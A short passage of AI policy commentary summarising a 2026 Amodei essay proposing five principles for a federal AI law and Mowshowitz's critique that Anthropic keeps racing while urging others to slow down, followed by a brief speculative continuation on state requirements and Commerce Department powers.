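In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for a federal law, covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Amodei wanted the law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposed using it to shield labs from lawsuits over harm they cause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with both points but objected that Anthropic was still racing to build more powerful AI while asking everyone to slow down, which pushes its competitors to race too.

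If a federal law let states add their own requirements, labs would have less uniform rules than they had hoped for, but most of the state requirements would differ only in strictness. To prevent contradictory demands, the law would also have to specify when the Commerce Department may restrict a model already on sale and whether a lab may share that model with regulators in allied countries.
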